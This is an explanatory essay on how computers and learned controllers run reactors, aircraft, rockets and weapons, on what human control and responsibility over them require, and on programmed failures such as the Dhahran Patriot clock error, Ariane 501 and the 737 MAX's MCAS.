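# Learned AI in reactor control, launch systems and weapons guidance, and human responsibility without human control

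## What does it mean for a machine to be in control and for a person to be responsible?

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor, airliner, rocket or guided weapon, is one whose failure can kill people or cause grave damage. Computers have run parts of these systems for decades, and for most of that time they followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some developers now use learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. By law and custom, a person such as a reactor operator, pilot or military commander is still responsible for what the system does. Whether that person also controls the system depends a good deal on how it works.

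### The control loop

A control system keeps a process where people want it. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a handbook module for people who run nuclear facilities, divides this work into measurement, comparison, computation and correction, and illustrates the steps with a water tank. A sensor measures the water level. A controller compares that level with the desired one and computes how far to open the supply valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process, and it lets in more or less water. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop and the returning measurement feedback.

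A reactor holds its power steady in the same way. Uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods into the core slows the reaction and pulling them out speeds it up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and publishes training texts about them. In the design that the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes, the rods respond to the temperature of the cooling water. The controller takes the measured average temperature, T_avg, and a reference temperature, T_ref, which it derives from steam pressure at the turbine and which therefore tracks how much power the turbine is drawing. The error is

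e = T_ref − T_avg

The sign of e sets the direction in which the rods move, and its size sets their speed.

When demand for electricity rises, the turbine takes more steam, which draws more heat out of the cooling water, so T_avg falls while T_ref rises. The error is now positive, so the drives pull the rods out. More neutrons survive to split atoms, power climbs and the water warms, which shrinks the error towards zero, and the rods stop. The controller's whole behaviour follows from one short rule. Nobody in the control room has touched anything, although an operator can also move the rods by hand, as the NRC notes in its training material on rod drives.

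Machines do this work because, when there are many readings to watch, requiring the operator to make every correction is impractical and sometimes impossible, according to the Department of Energy's module.

### Protection kept apart from control

The rod controller can break or face a disturbance too large for it to correct. Reactors therefore have a separate protection system that forces the plant into a safe state when it crosses a limit. In the Westinghouse design, the system's main action is the reactor trip. Current in magnetic coils holds the rods up, and it flows through two breakers in series. If either opens, the current stops and gravity drops every rod into the core.

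The protection chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes a protection system that is independent of all the control systems. The two share some sensors. The NRC gives the example of the detectors outside the core, which measure power by counting leaking neutrons and send signals to both. But any signal the control side takes from a protection channel passes through an isolation amplifier, which stops a short circuit on the control side from travelling back. A broken controller can therefore drive the plant towards a limit without disabling the equipment that acts at that limit.

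Risk figures in the manual for two American plants, Surry and Sequoyah, indicate how much depends on the protection system. Its failures account for only 6.3% of the sequences that lead to core damage at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah. But if the system never worked, the risk of core damage would rise by a factor of 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah.

Part of that reliability comes from voting. Four separate channels measure the pressure in the cooling system, and each one trips when its reading passes 2,385 pounds per square inch. The reactor shuts down when any two of the four have tripped. With one faulty channel the rule changes, and how it changes depends on the fault:

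| State of the faulty channel | Effect on the count | Rule for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| It loses power or reads falsely high | One standing vote for shutdown | One out of three |
| It sticks at a normal reading | No vote | Two out of three |
| A technician bypasses it for testing | No vote | Two out of three |

In every row, the reactor keeps running while pressure is normal and shuts down when the three healthy channels detect that it is too high. The manual works through the case in the first row, and an NRC document on testing protection systems describes the case in the last row.

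A little arithmetic shows why designers chose two votes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance, p, of missing a real excess of pressure, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least three channels miss it, and the probability of that is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. Requiring only one vote would do better still on this score, but it would make false alarms far more common. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of tripping without cause, a one-vote rule shuts the reactor down needlessly about 4% of the time, against 0.06% for a two-vote rule.

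This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, violates that assumption. If a shared flaw disabled all four channels once in 10,000 demands, that failure would be about 25 times more likely than the one computed above. To reduce this risk, the Westinghouse design gives each channel its own cable routes, equipment racks and power source, and monitors many quantities besides pressure.

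### Automation, autonomy and learning

Both systems described so far are examples of automation, in which a machine carries out a task by rules fixed in advance. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use reactor protection as their example of automation in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They call a system autonomous only if it can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

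The line is less sharp than it sounds, because the rod controller also handles disturbances that no engineer listed individually. A single formula covers them all, and the controller cannot depart from it. Autonomy is better understood as a matter of degree, and the three regulators place it on a scale from tools that inform a human decision to systems that run with little or no oversight.

Learned behaviour and autonomy are separate properties of a system. A learned component that flags suspicious welds for an inspector has almost no autonomy, and the regulators point out that an autonomous system need not contain anything learned.

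The most common learned component is the neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable quantities called weights. Readings enter as numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives the output.

At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Suppose that developers want the network to predict the temperature of the cooling water one minute ahead. They collect thousands of past readings, each paired with the temperature that followed. A training program runs the examples through the network and computes the average squared gap between prediction and fact, called the loss, L. It then calculates for every weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers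 it:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of repetitions the predictions become good enough, and the developers check them against data that the training program never used. No one writes a rule about water temperature, and whatever rule the network follows is spread across its weights.

Developers often train a controller with reinforcement learning, which uses a formula for reward instead of a list of correct answers. For the control rods, the formula might subtract points every second for the squared temperature error, and a few more for each rod movement, to reduce wear on the machinery. The program then runs a simulated reactor again and again, trying different rod movements, some of them at random. After each batch of runs, it adjusts the weights to make movements that led to a higher total reward more likely. Because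 the total matters more than the immediate reward, the program can learn moves that help only later, such as inserting the rods a little before the temperature peaks.

Training produces a policy, which maps each state of the plant to an action. The policy replaces the rule on the card, while the sensors and the rods stay the same. Developers can freeze its weights before installation or let them keep changing in service. Either way, the training gives grounds for relying on the policy only in conditions like those in the simulator. Engineers call a departure from those conditions distribution shift.

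### What a person needs in order to control a machine

Designers of such systems commonly describe the human role by its place in the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. A learned policy running a reactor's control rods would display a proposed movement and move the rods only after the operator accepted it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The policy would move the rods without waiting for approval, and the operator could switch to manual control.

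The time available often determines which arrangement is possible. The three regulators distinguish applications where people can check an output before anything acts on it from those where a check may be technically possible but not within a reasonable time. If an application of the second kind could seriously affect safety, either the AI must function properly or more robust equipment must compensate for its failures. The regulators suggest AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as a possible example.

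Neither label shows that the person has control. An operator who must accept a proposal every four seconds, with no means of judging it, is formally in the loop. To control the machine, she needs information about the plant and what the machine is doing to it, enough understanding to tell a sound action from a bad one, time to make that judgement before the action takes effect, and a working means of intervention.

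The ordinary control station described in the Department of Energy's module provides two of the four: information and a means of intervention. Its indicators show the desired value, the deviation from it and the controller's output. Operators can switch between automatic and manual control and use a knob to set the output by hand. Understanding comes from training. The three regulators observe that reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits and so readily recognise when one is malfunctioning, whereas many modern AI systems give the user little information about how an input led to an output. The regulators also say designers should work out how a handover happens, how anyone notices the need for one, and when control may return to the machine.

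No instrument on the panel gives an operator more time, but understanding the machine can make up for some of the shortage. An operator who already knows what the machine will do in a given state can decide beforehand whether to allow it, and then has less to judge in the moment.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a temperature sensor drifts, so a learned controller pulls the control rods too far out, damaging the fuel before the protection system trips the reactor. Who or what was responsible? The question has at least four meanings, and they can have different answers.

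Calling the sensor and the controller responsible for the damage can mean only that they caused it, just as a storm can be responsible for a power cut, without criticising either. Responsibility can also mean a duty, such as the job of looking after the plant. Duties exist before anything goes wrong. They can fall on both the operator on shift and the company that holds the licence, which has to demonstrate to the regulator that it adequately controls the risks. Liability is the legal question of who must pay or face a penalty. The law can make a company pay for damage even if nobody there made a mistake. Blame is a moral judgement on a person, and it normally requires that the person could have known better and done otherwise. Ignorance is no excuse if it came from neglect, for instance if the operator had skipped the training.

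The sources on reactor control use "responsibility" without always distinguishing duty from blame. The Department of Energy tells operators that automatic control systems "neither replace nor relieve the operator of the responsibility for maintaining the ..." This is a duty, and the module adds that the operator must be able to take over if the system fails. The three regulators, writing about AI, are less definite. They write that when a machine makes decisions in the plant, the human "may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine", which could affect how regulators license operators. A regulator can settle the question of duty by writing a rule, but not the question of blame, because a new licence condition does not give the operator more time to act.

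In a hypothetical example, an operator is legally in charge of a reactor where a learned policy makes ten adjustments a second. Her displays are accurate and her manual switch works. She needs ten seconds to notice an odd pattern, work out what it means and reach for the switch, and the policy makes a hundred more adjustments in that time. If the damage occurs in the third second, she had no opportunity to prevent it, even though she had a duty to do so and may be liable.

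People seem to accept that the protection system acts faster than any operator, but its behaviour is simple enough to know in advance. Four channels that can each be tripped or untripped give sixteen combinations, eleven of which call for a shutdown, and the manual describes a test of every combination. The system always responds to excess pressure by dropping the rods. People used their judgement when they set the limits, with as much time as they needed. The operator in the example has no such knowledge unless someone can establish beforehand what the learned policy will do. If nobody can, people looking for someone to blame will turn to the developers, the company and the regulator, and they may find no one who meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

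## How did reactors, rockets and weapons come to depend on computers?

Engineers gave work to computers for four main reasons: the work had to happen faster than a person can react, the machine was too unstable to steady by hand, the crew had too much to do, or a computer was cheaper. The reason affects whether people could do the job again if they had to. They could resume work that was automated only to save money, but not work that requires forty corrections a second.

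### Reactors

Operators of the early power reactors worked in front of walls of dials, pen recorders and switches. The equipment behind the walls was analogue, meaning that a voltage or an air pressure represented each temperature and flow. Operators started pumps, lined up valves and set power levels. The fastest work was automatic before any plant had a computer. Simple circuits made the constant small corrections, and relays shut the reactor down in an emergency.

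Canada was early to replace the circuits with programs. Its CANDU reactors have wide cores in which power can rise on one side while it falls on the other, so a controller has to balance power between regions as well as regulate the total. *Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations* (Gilbert, 1985) describes the computers that did this. Gilbert managed electronic systems at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which designed the reactors. The prototype at Douglas Point had one computer, which scanned alarms, monitored temperatures and regulated power. Commercial reactors, from 1971, each had two. Both computers received every reading and ran the same control programs, but only one, the master, sent its outputs to the plant. If a self-check found a fault, the standby took over. Gilbert put the availability of this arrangement at 99.8%, which means it was unavailable for about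 17 hours a year.

Refineries of the period commonly kept manual controls in case the central computer stopped, but AECL set out very early to do without them. Operators still chose the power level and watched the displays, but they no longer had a set of hand controls for keeping the plant running if the computer failed. In one CANDU design, a scanner checked 2,000 on-off signals 300 times a second, a task no operator could do. Operators at other reactors could still hold a steady power level by moving the rods themselves, so the reasons for giving that task to a computer were workload and cost.

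The next step was to computerize the shutdown systems. Each reactor at Darlington, a four-reactor station east of Toronto, has two. One drops 32 rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Earlier CANDU stations used analogue comparators and relays to decide when to shut down. Gilbert listed the benefits of computers as lower cost, more flexible logic, easier testing, better displays and better availability. Speed was not on the list, because the relays were already fast enough. The change did not reduce what operators had to do in an emergency, but it did affect the engineers and regulators who had to satisfy themselves that the system would work.

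Benner and Arndt (2021), in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure and where it goes*, explain why that was hard. An analogue circuit follows well-known physics, so if it behaves properly at a sample of inputs, engineers can be fairly confident about the inputs in between. They can't assume this of a program, because a small error can cause unexpected behaviour at only one particular value. Testing every value would take too long. Darlington's computers used 16-bit numbers, so two readings could combine in 2³² ways, or about 4.3 billion. Testing one combination per pass of the program, roughly every 50 milliseconds, would take nearly seven years, and the system had far more than two inputs.

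For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed most of the people involved in computerising reactor shutdown at Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility. In 1982 Canada's regulator, then the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility that it had no objection in principle to computerised shutdown, and asked for a system as simple as past designs. By 1985 the regulator's auditors were complaining that coding had begun before the specification was issued. In 1987 the regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his doubts about software in critical roles. He judged the documentation too poor for anyone to review the programs, and recommended restructuring them. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that the code had a good record in testing and that a rewrite could introduce new errors.

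Both sides eventually accepted a line-by-line inspection of about 26,000 lines of code, which worked as follows:

1. One team rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables, giving a result for every possible condition.
2. A second team worked backwards from the code and produced a table for each routine, showing its outputs in terms of its inputs.
3. A third team compared the two sets and investigated each difference.
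4. The utility and AECL walked the regulator through the results.

Such a comparison can catch discrepancies that tests miss. For example, a channel might be required to trip when pressure is at or above a limit, but the programmer has written only "above". Tests at a hundred pressures may all pass. The two tables will still differ on the one line where pressure equals the limit, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

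The work took about 35 person-years and filled 25 thick binders for each shutdown system. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save it a million Canadian dollars. Verification alone cost about four million, a quarter of the price of the shutdown computers, and the licence came at least two or three months late, at 20 million dollars a month in interest. (Parnas noted that vibration and faulty bearings were also holding the station up.)

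The inspection's cost is clearer than its effect on the reactors' safety. Parnas said it exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. But the AECL engineer who led the rewriting of the requirements remembered no major discrepancies, and both companies thought the software had already been good enough. A separate hazard analysis used the computer scientist Nancy Leveson's method of tracing possible accidents back through the code. It found no dangerous error but prompted 42 changes. The inspection did at least give the regulator grounds for a decision, which years of testing and auditing had failed to do.

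The regulator conditionally approved full-power operation in February 1990, in a letter that called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, report that the first licence allowed no changes to the software, since any change might have meant repeating the whole exercise. The redesigned version isolated the parts most likely to change, and its developers split the checking into two smaller steps, first comparing the design with the requirements and then the code with the design. Wassyng had worked on the original inspection, and he and his colleagues object to critics who judge the later method by the cost of that first attempt.

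Britain faced the same problem at Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995, and kept a simpler system in reserve. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989), so a programming mistake could disable the first without affecting the second. The nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software into operation until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The British Computer Society was uneasy and sent an open letter with suggestions, but the inspectorate thought they raised no new safety issue (Hansard, 1993). Analysts examined the finished program with MALPAS, a tool for checking code mathematically without running it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor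 protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reported plans to use MALPAS for an even larger proof at Britain's next station.

American plants converted much more slowly. Benner and Arndt write that the main worry was common-cause failure, because channels running the same program share any error in it. In the 1990s the NRC decided to treat such a failure as unlikely but possible, and to require some way of coping with it. Utilities complained for years afterwards that they could not predict what the agency would accept.

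At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, replacing the protection system took far longer than replacing the control system. The plant's owner, Duke Energy, had a digital control system running by late 1998. Failed parts in the old one had often caused two reactor trips a year, and the trade magazine POWER reported none from equipment failures in the new one. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Duke approved the protection project internally in 2003, applied to the NRC in 2006, withdrew the application because the design was unfinished, and applied again in 2008. The radio station WFAE reported in 2011 that the project cost about $250 million for three reactors, and that Duke undertook it partly because few suppliers still made the analogue parts.

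Even then, other owners held back. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributes this to the perceived regulatory and financial risk of going first under a newer licensing process. In January 2026, the NRC allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, the first such retrofit it had authorised at an operating plant (NRC, 2026). Much of the American fleet was still analogue. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) shows that the project also changes operators' work by adding "automated operator aids" that carry out various safety-system operations. American operators had managed without such aids for decades, so ageing equipment, reliability and workload explain the upgrade better than human reaction time does.

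### Aircraft and spacecraft

Flight gave engineers a stronger reason to rely on computers, because no astronaut could do the necessary calculations in his head. With no air to steady it, the Apollo lunar module had to slow down from orbital speed using one engine while small thrusters kept it pointing the right way. Its computer, which held fewer than 40,000 words of memory, added up accelerometer readings to estimate speed and position, corrected the estimate with radar, and calculated a new thrust direction every two seconds.

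In the last few hundred feet of all six landings, the commander took over part of the job, tilting the craft with a hand controller and adjusting its rate of descent with a switch. The computer still fired the thrusters and set the throttle. Neil Armstrong used this mode on Apollo 11 to fly past a field of boulders that the automatic landing would have taken him into. A person could choose a landing spot better than the software of 1969 could, and the designers had allowed for this.

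NASA then put an Apollo computer into an F-8 fighter. In most aircraft of the time, rods, cables and hydraulics connected the pilot's stick to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In the F-8, the stick sent the computer electrical signals for the movement the pilot wanted, and the computer moved the surfaces. Engineers call this digital fly-by-wire, and the F-8 first flew with it in May 1972. The aircraft had no mechanical backup, only a simpler electronic one.

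The F-8 was a stable aircraft that people had flown by hand for years. Fly-by-wire also made it practical to build aircraft that nobody could fly by hand. A stable aircraft tends to return to level flight after a gust, but pays for this with extra drag and slower turns. In an unstable one, a small disturbance keeps growing:

θ(t) = θ₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here θ₀ is the initial error in the angle of the nose, and T is the time the error takes to double. If T is 0.15 seconds and the pilot needs 0.3 seconds to react, an error of one degree grows to four degrees before she reacts, and to sixteen if she takes another 0.3 seconds. NASA's experimental X-29, a forward-swept-wing aircraft that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that its computers made up to forty corrections a second. The pilot chose where to fly, but the aircraft would have broken up almost at once without the computers.

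The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to airline passengers in 1988. Its airframe is stable enough for a person to fly, so airlines could have left the basic flying to people, as they had for half a century. Airbus used computers because they saved weight and maintenance, reduced workload and allowed it to add limits that earlier airliners lacked. When the pilot pulls the sidestick back, she commands a certain upward acceleration, and the computers calculate the surface movements that produce it. In normal operation they also block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Airbus used two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software, so that one mistake would not disable them all. It also kept a mechanical connection to the rudder and the tail trim.

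Space Shuttle launches also depended on decisions made within seconds. A computer could shut down the Shuttle's three liquid-fuelled engines, but nothing could put out its two solid boosters once they were lit. The engines therefore started about 6.6 seconds before lift-off, to allow time to check them. Launch controllers ran the countdown with a ground computer and could stop it when they saw a problem. With 31 seconds left, the Shuttle's own computers took over the sequence. They started the engines a fraction of a second apart, checked that each built up thrust properly, and lit the boosters only if all three had.

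Five times between 1984 and 1994, the Shuttle's computers shut the engines down after ignition, the last time 1.9 seconds before liftoff. No controller could have compared hundreds of readings and acted in that time. Automatic shutdown was older than the Shuttle. In December 1965, equipment on the Gemini 6A rocket stopped its engines about a second after they lit. The spacecraft's clock had started as if the rocket had left the pad, and under the mission rules the commander, Wally Schirra, should have ejected himself and his crewmate. He had felt no movement, so he did not eject, and the same rocket carried them to orbit three days later. The Shuttle's sequencer took over the engine shutdown, which had never been human work, and left the crew and controllers to decide what to do next with a fueled vehicle on the pad.

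A human range safety officer used to be responsible for destroying a rocket that strayed towards a town. The officer watched radar tracks and a display of where the rocket would land if its engines stopped. If that point crossed a line drawn in advance, he sent a coded radio command that set off explosives on board. In 1986 an officer did this to Challenger's two boosters, which were still flying after the Shuttle had broken apart.

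The officer already depended on a computer for the predicted landing point. Leaving out air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h, climbing at speed u and moving sideways at speed v, comes down at a distance of

d = v × (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At a height of 10 kilometres, with u at 300 metres a second and v at 200, that is about 17 kilometres away. Every extra 10 metres a second of sideways speed moves the point by another 850 metres, so an officer may have only seconds.

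Autonomous flight termination moves the decision to destroy a rocket onto the rocket itself. A unit on board takes its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, predicts where the rocket would fall, and fires the charges if the safety lines and other rules loaded by engineers before launch require it. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The old arrangement had worked for decades, but it needed radars, transmitters and staff for every launch, which became a burden as launches multiplied and boosters began flying back to land. People still set the lines, but no officer can make an exception or hesitate during the flight. Automating the decision to fire also does not ensure that the charges destroy the rocket promptly. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the rocket held together for roughly 40 seconds after the charges went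 off.

### Weapons

By the early 1950s, people could no longer process radar reports fast enough for air defence. Radar operators read positions off their screens and telephoned them to a control centre, where other people marked them on a board and controllers directed fighter pilots towards the bombers by radio. A big raid by jets would have produced more reports than the staff could plot, and each position would have been out of date by the time it was marked.

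In 1958 the US Air Force began using SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend against bombers. Radars sent data by telephone line to huge computers, which combined it into tracks, calculated interception courses, and could send steering commands to a fighter's autopilot or an unmanned missile. Operators pointed light-sensitive "guns" at a screen to select a track, identify it and assign a weapon. The computers had replaced the people who plotted tracks by hand, and a mass attack would have involved too many aircraft for people to take that work back. Officers still decided whether a track was hostile, and they had minutes to do so because bombers took hours to arrive. Later computers watched for nuclear missiles, which could arrive within minutes.

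A missile skimming the sea leaves a ship little time to respond. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980, is a last defence with a range of about a kilometre and a half. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds. Gunners traditionally aimed by eye or followed a fire-control team's instructions, and corrected their aim by watching their tracer rounds. Phalanx automates this correction. Its radar tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets, and its computer moves the barrels to reduce the gap between them.

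Crews can set Phalanx to fire only when a person presses the button, or to search, select and shoot on its own. In the automatic setting, they decide earlier, when they judge that anything fast and closing on the ship in that area is likely to be an enemy missile. They can still order it to hold fire if they recognise a mistake within the five seconds. A human gunner cannot aim at such a missile but could in principle still give permission to shoot, though this would take up some of those seconds.

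Aegis, the radar and missile system that went to sea on American cruisers in 1983, covers far greater distances and has more settings. The crew can select and approve each engagement themselves, or have the computer prepare it and wait for their approval. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at any track that fits conditions the crew entered beforehand, unless someone stops it. These conditions, which the Navy calls doctrine, might cover a track's speed, height, direction and failure to answer a friendly identification signal. A captain can keep the approval step in a crowded strait and drop it in open ocean under attack by dozens of missiles. The designers mainly feared a Soviet attack of that size, which would have given a crew too many targets to approve one by one.

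The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system from the same decade, offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and ranks targets, but an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes.

Engineers first designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft. A jet at 250 metres a second needs nearly seven minutes to cross 100 kilometres, long enough for a crew to question an identification if only a few aircraft are coming. The Army later adapted the system to shoot down ballistic missiles, which can cross the same distance in about a minute and come within Patriot's range only near the end. The automatic mode had been a way to cope with large numbers of aircraft, but it became almost necessary against missiles. The same crews had to handle both aircraft and missiles on the same screens,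 and in 2003 Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft.

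## Why do programmed systems fail while doing what they were programmed to do?

Programmers write software for the conditions they expect. If the actual conditions differ, the computer still follows its instructions, and the result can be disastrous even when the hardware works perfectly. Wrong expectations contributed to the failure of several systems that had no learned components: a missile battery in 1991, a rocket in 1996, a reactor's pumps in 2006 and two airliners in 2018 and 2019.

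### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so it read 36,000 after an hour. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to turn that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting off the rest left a value of about 0.099999905, which is too small by 0.000000095. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks of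 the clock, the error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud flies at about 1,700 metres a second, so it covers nearly 600 metres in that time. (GAO's own figure of 687 metres implies a somewhat faster missile.)

Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it picks up something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and looks only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object turns up there, the computer treats it as a Scud. GAO calculated how far the gate would drift from the target:

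| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The slow clock only partly explains the miss. The prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, so almost all of the error would have cancelled out if the computer had shortened both times equally. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers adapting Patriot to ballistic missiles had written a more accurate time conversion but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. As a result, the computer subtracted a time that contained the error from one that did not.

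The original designers had expected Patriot batteries in Europe to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place. Israeli crews recorded data from their own Patriots, and on 11 February the Army's project office learned from them that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The office's staff said that Patriot loses a Scud at a shift of 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to calculate this limit.

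Army officials released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February they warned crews that very long run times could shift the range gate. They did not say how long was too long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Rebooting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

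### Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reconstructed the failure step by step in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its direction and motion. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned each unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could halt the countdown in its last seconds and resume without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because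 they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The routine calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's sideways speed. It held the result as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number no longer fitted. What followed took a little over two seconds:

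1. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, running the same program on the same motion, did likewise.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
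5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The backup unit protected against a random breakdown, but not against a common-cause failure such as a mistake in the program that both units ran. Identical copies of a trained model would share their errors in the same way. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken unit makes sense when a healthy one can take over, but here the hardware in both units was healthy, and both shut down as the specification required.

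Engineers had looked for this type of error. They found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% of its capacity and partly because they believed those variables were physically limited or had a wide margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But nobody checked the belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the companies involved had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

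Testing could still have exposed the mistake. The project first planned to include the real units in simulated flights, but in 1992 decided to represent them with simpler software. The board accepted the technical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals, but still thought the decision was risky. When engineers later fed the actual trajectory into the unit's software, it failed just as it had in flight. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct, the opposite of the programme's approach.

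### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high relative to the oncoming air. The angle between the two is called the angle of attack, and an aircraft stalls if it gets too large. Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Indonesian investigators counted this reliance on a single sensor among nine factors in the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

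The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, analysed Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots moved the stabilizer back with the switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS began again, because the false reading had not changed. MCAS did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully undo the last few movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

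Partial corrections were dangerous because MCAS activated repeatedly. If a pilot reverses four-fifths of each MCAS movement, the stabilizer is out of position by one full movement after five activations, and the pilot has to pull correspondingly harder on the control column.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it at once, as federal guidance allowed. In the simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings it would cause. On the real flights, a false reading also shook the captain's control column, the usual warning of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The NTSB concluded that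 Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

Boeing followed guidance implying that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2020, investigators for the US House transportation committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

Boeing had presented the MAX as an update that needed little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS, according to Newser's summary of the Indonesian findings. Pilots had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included two switches that cut power to the motor. Boeing expected them to recognise continuous movement as a runaway, but MCAS kept stopping and starting.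 A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before the crash. That captain cut power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return, then cut it again and finished the flight by hand.

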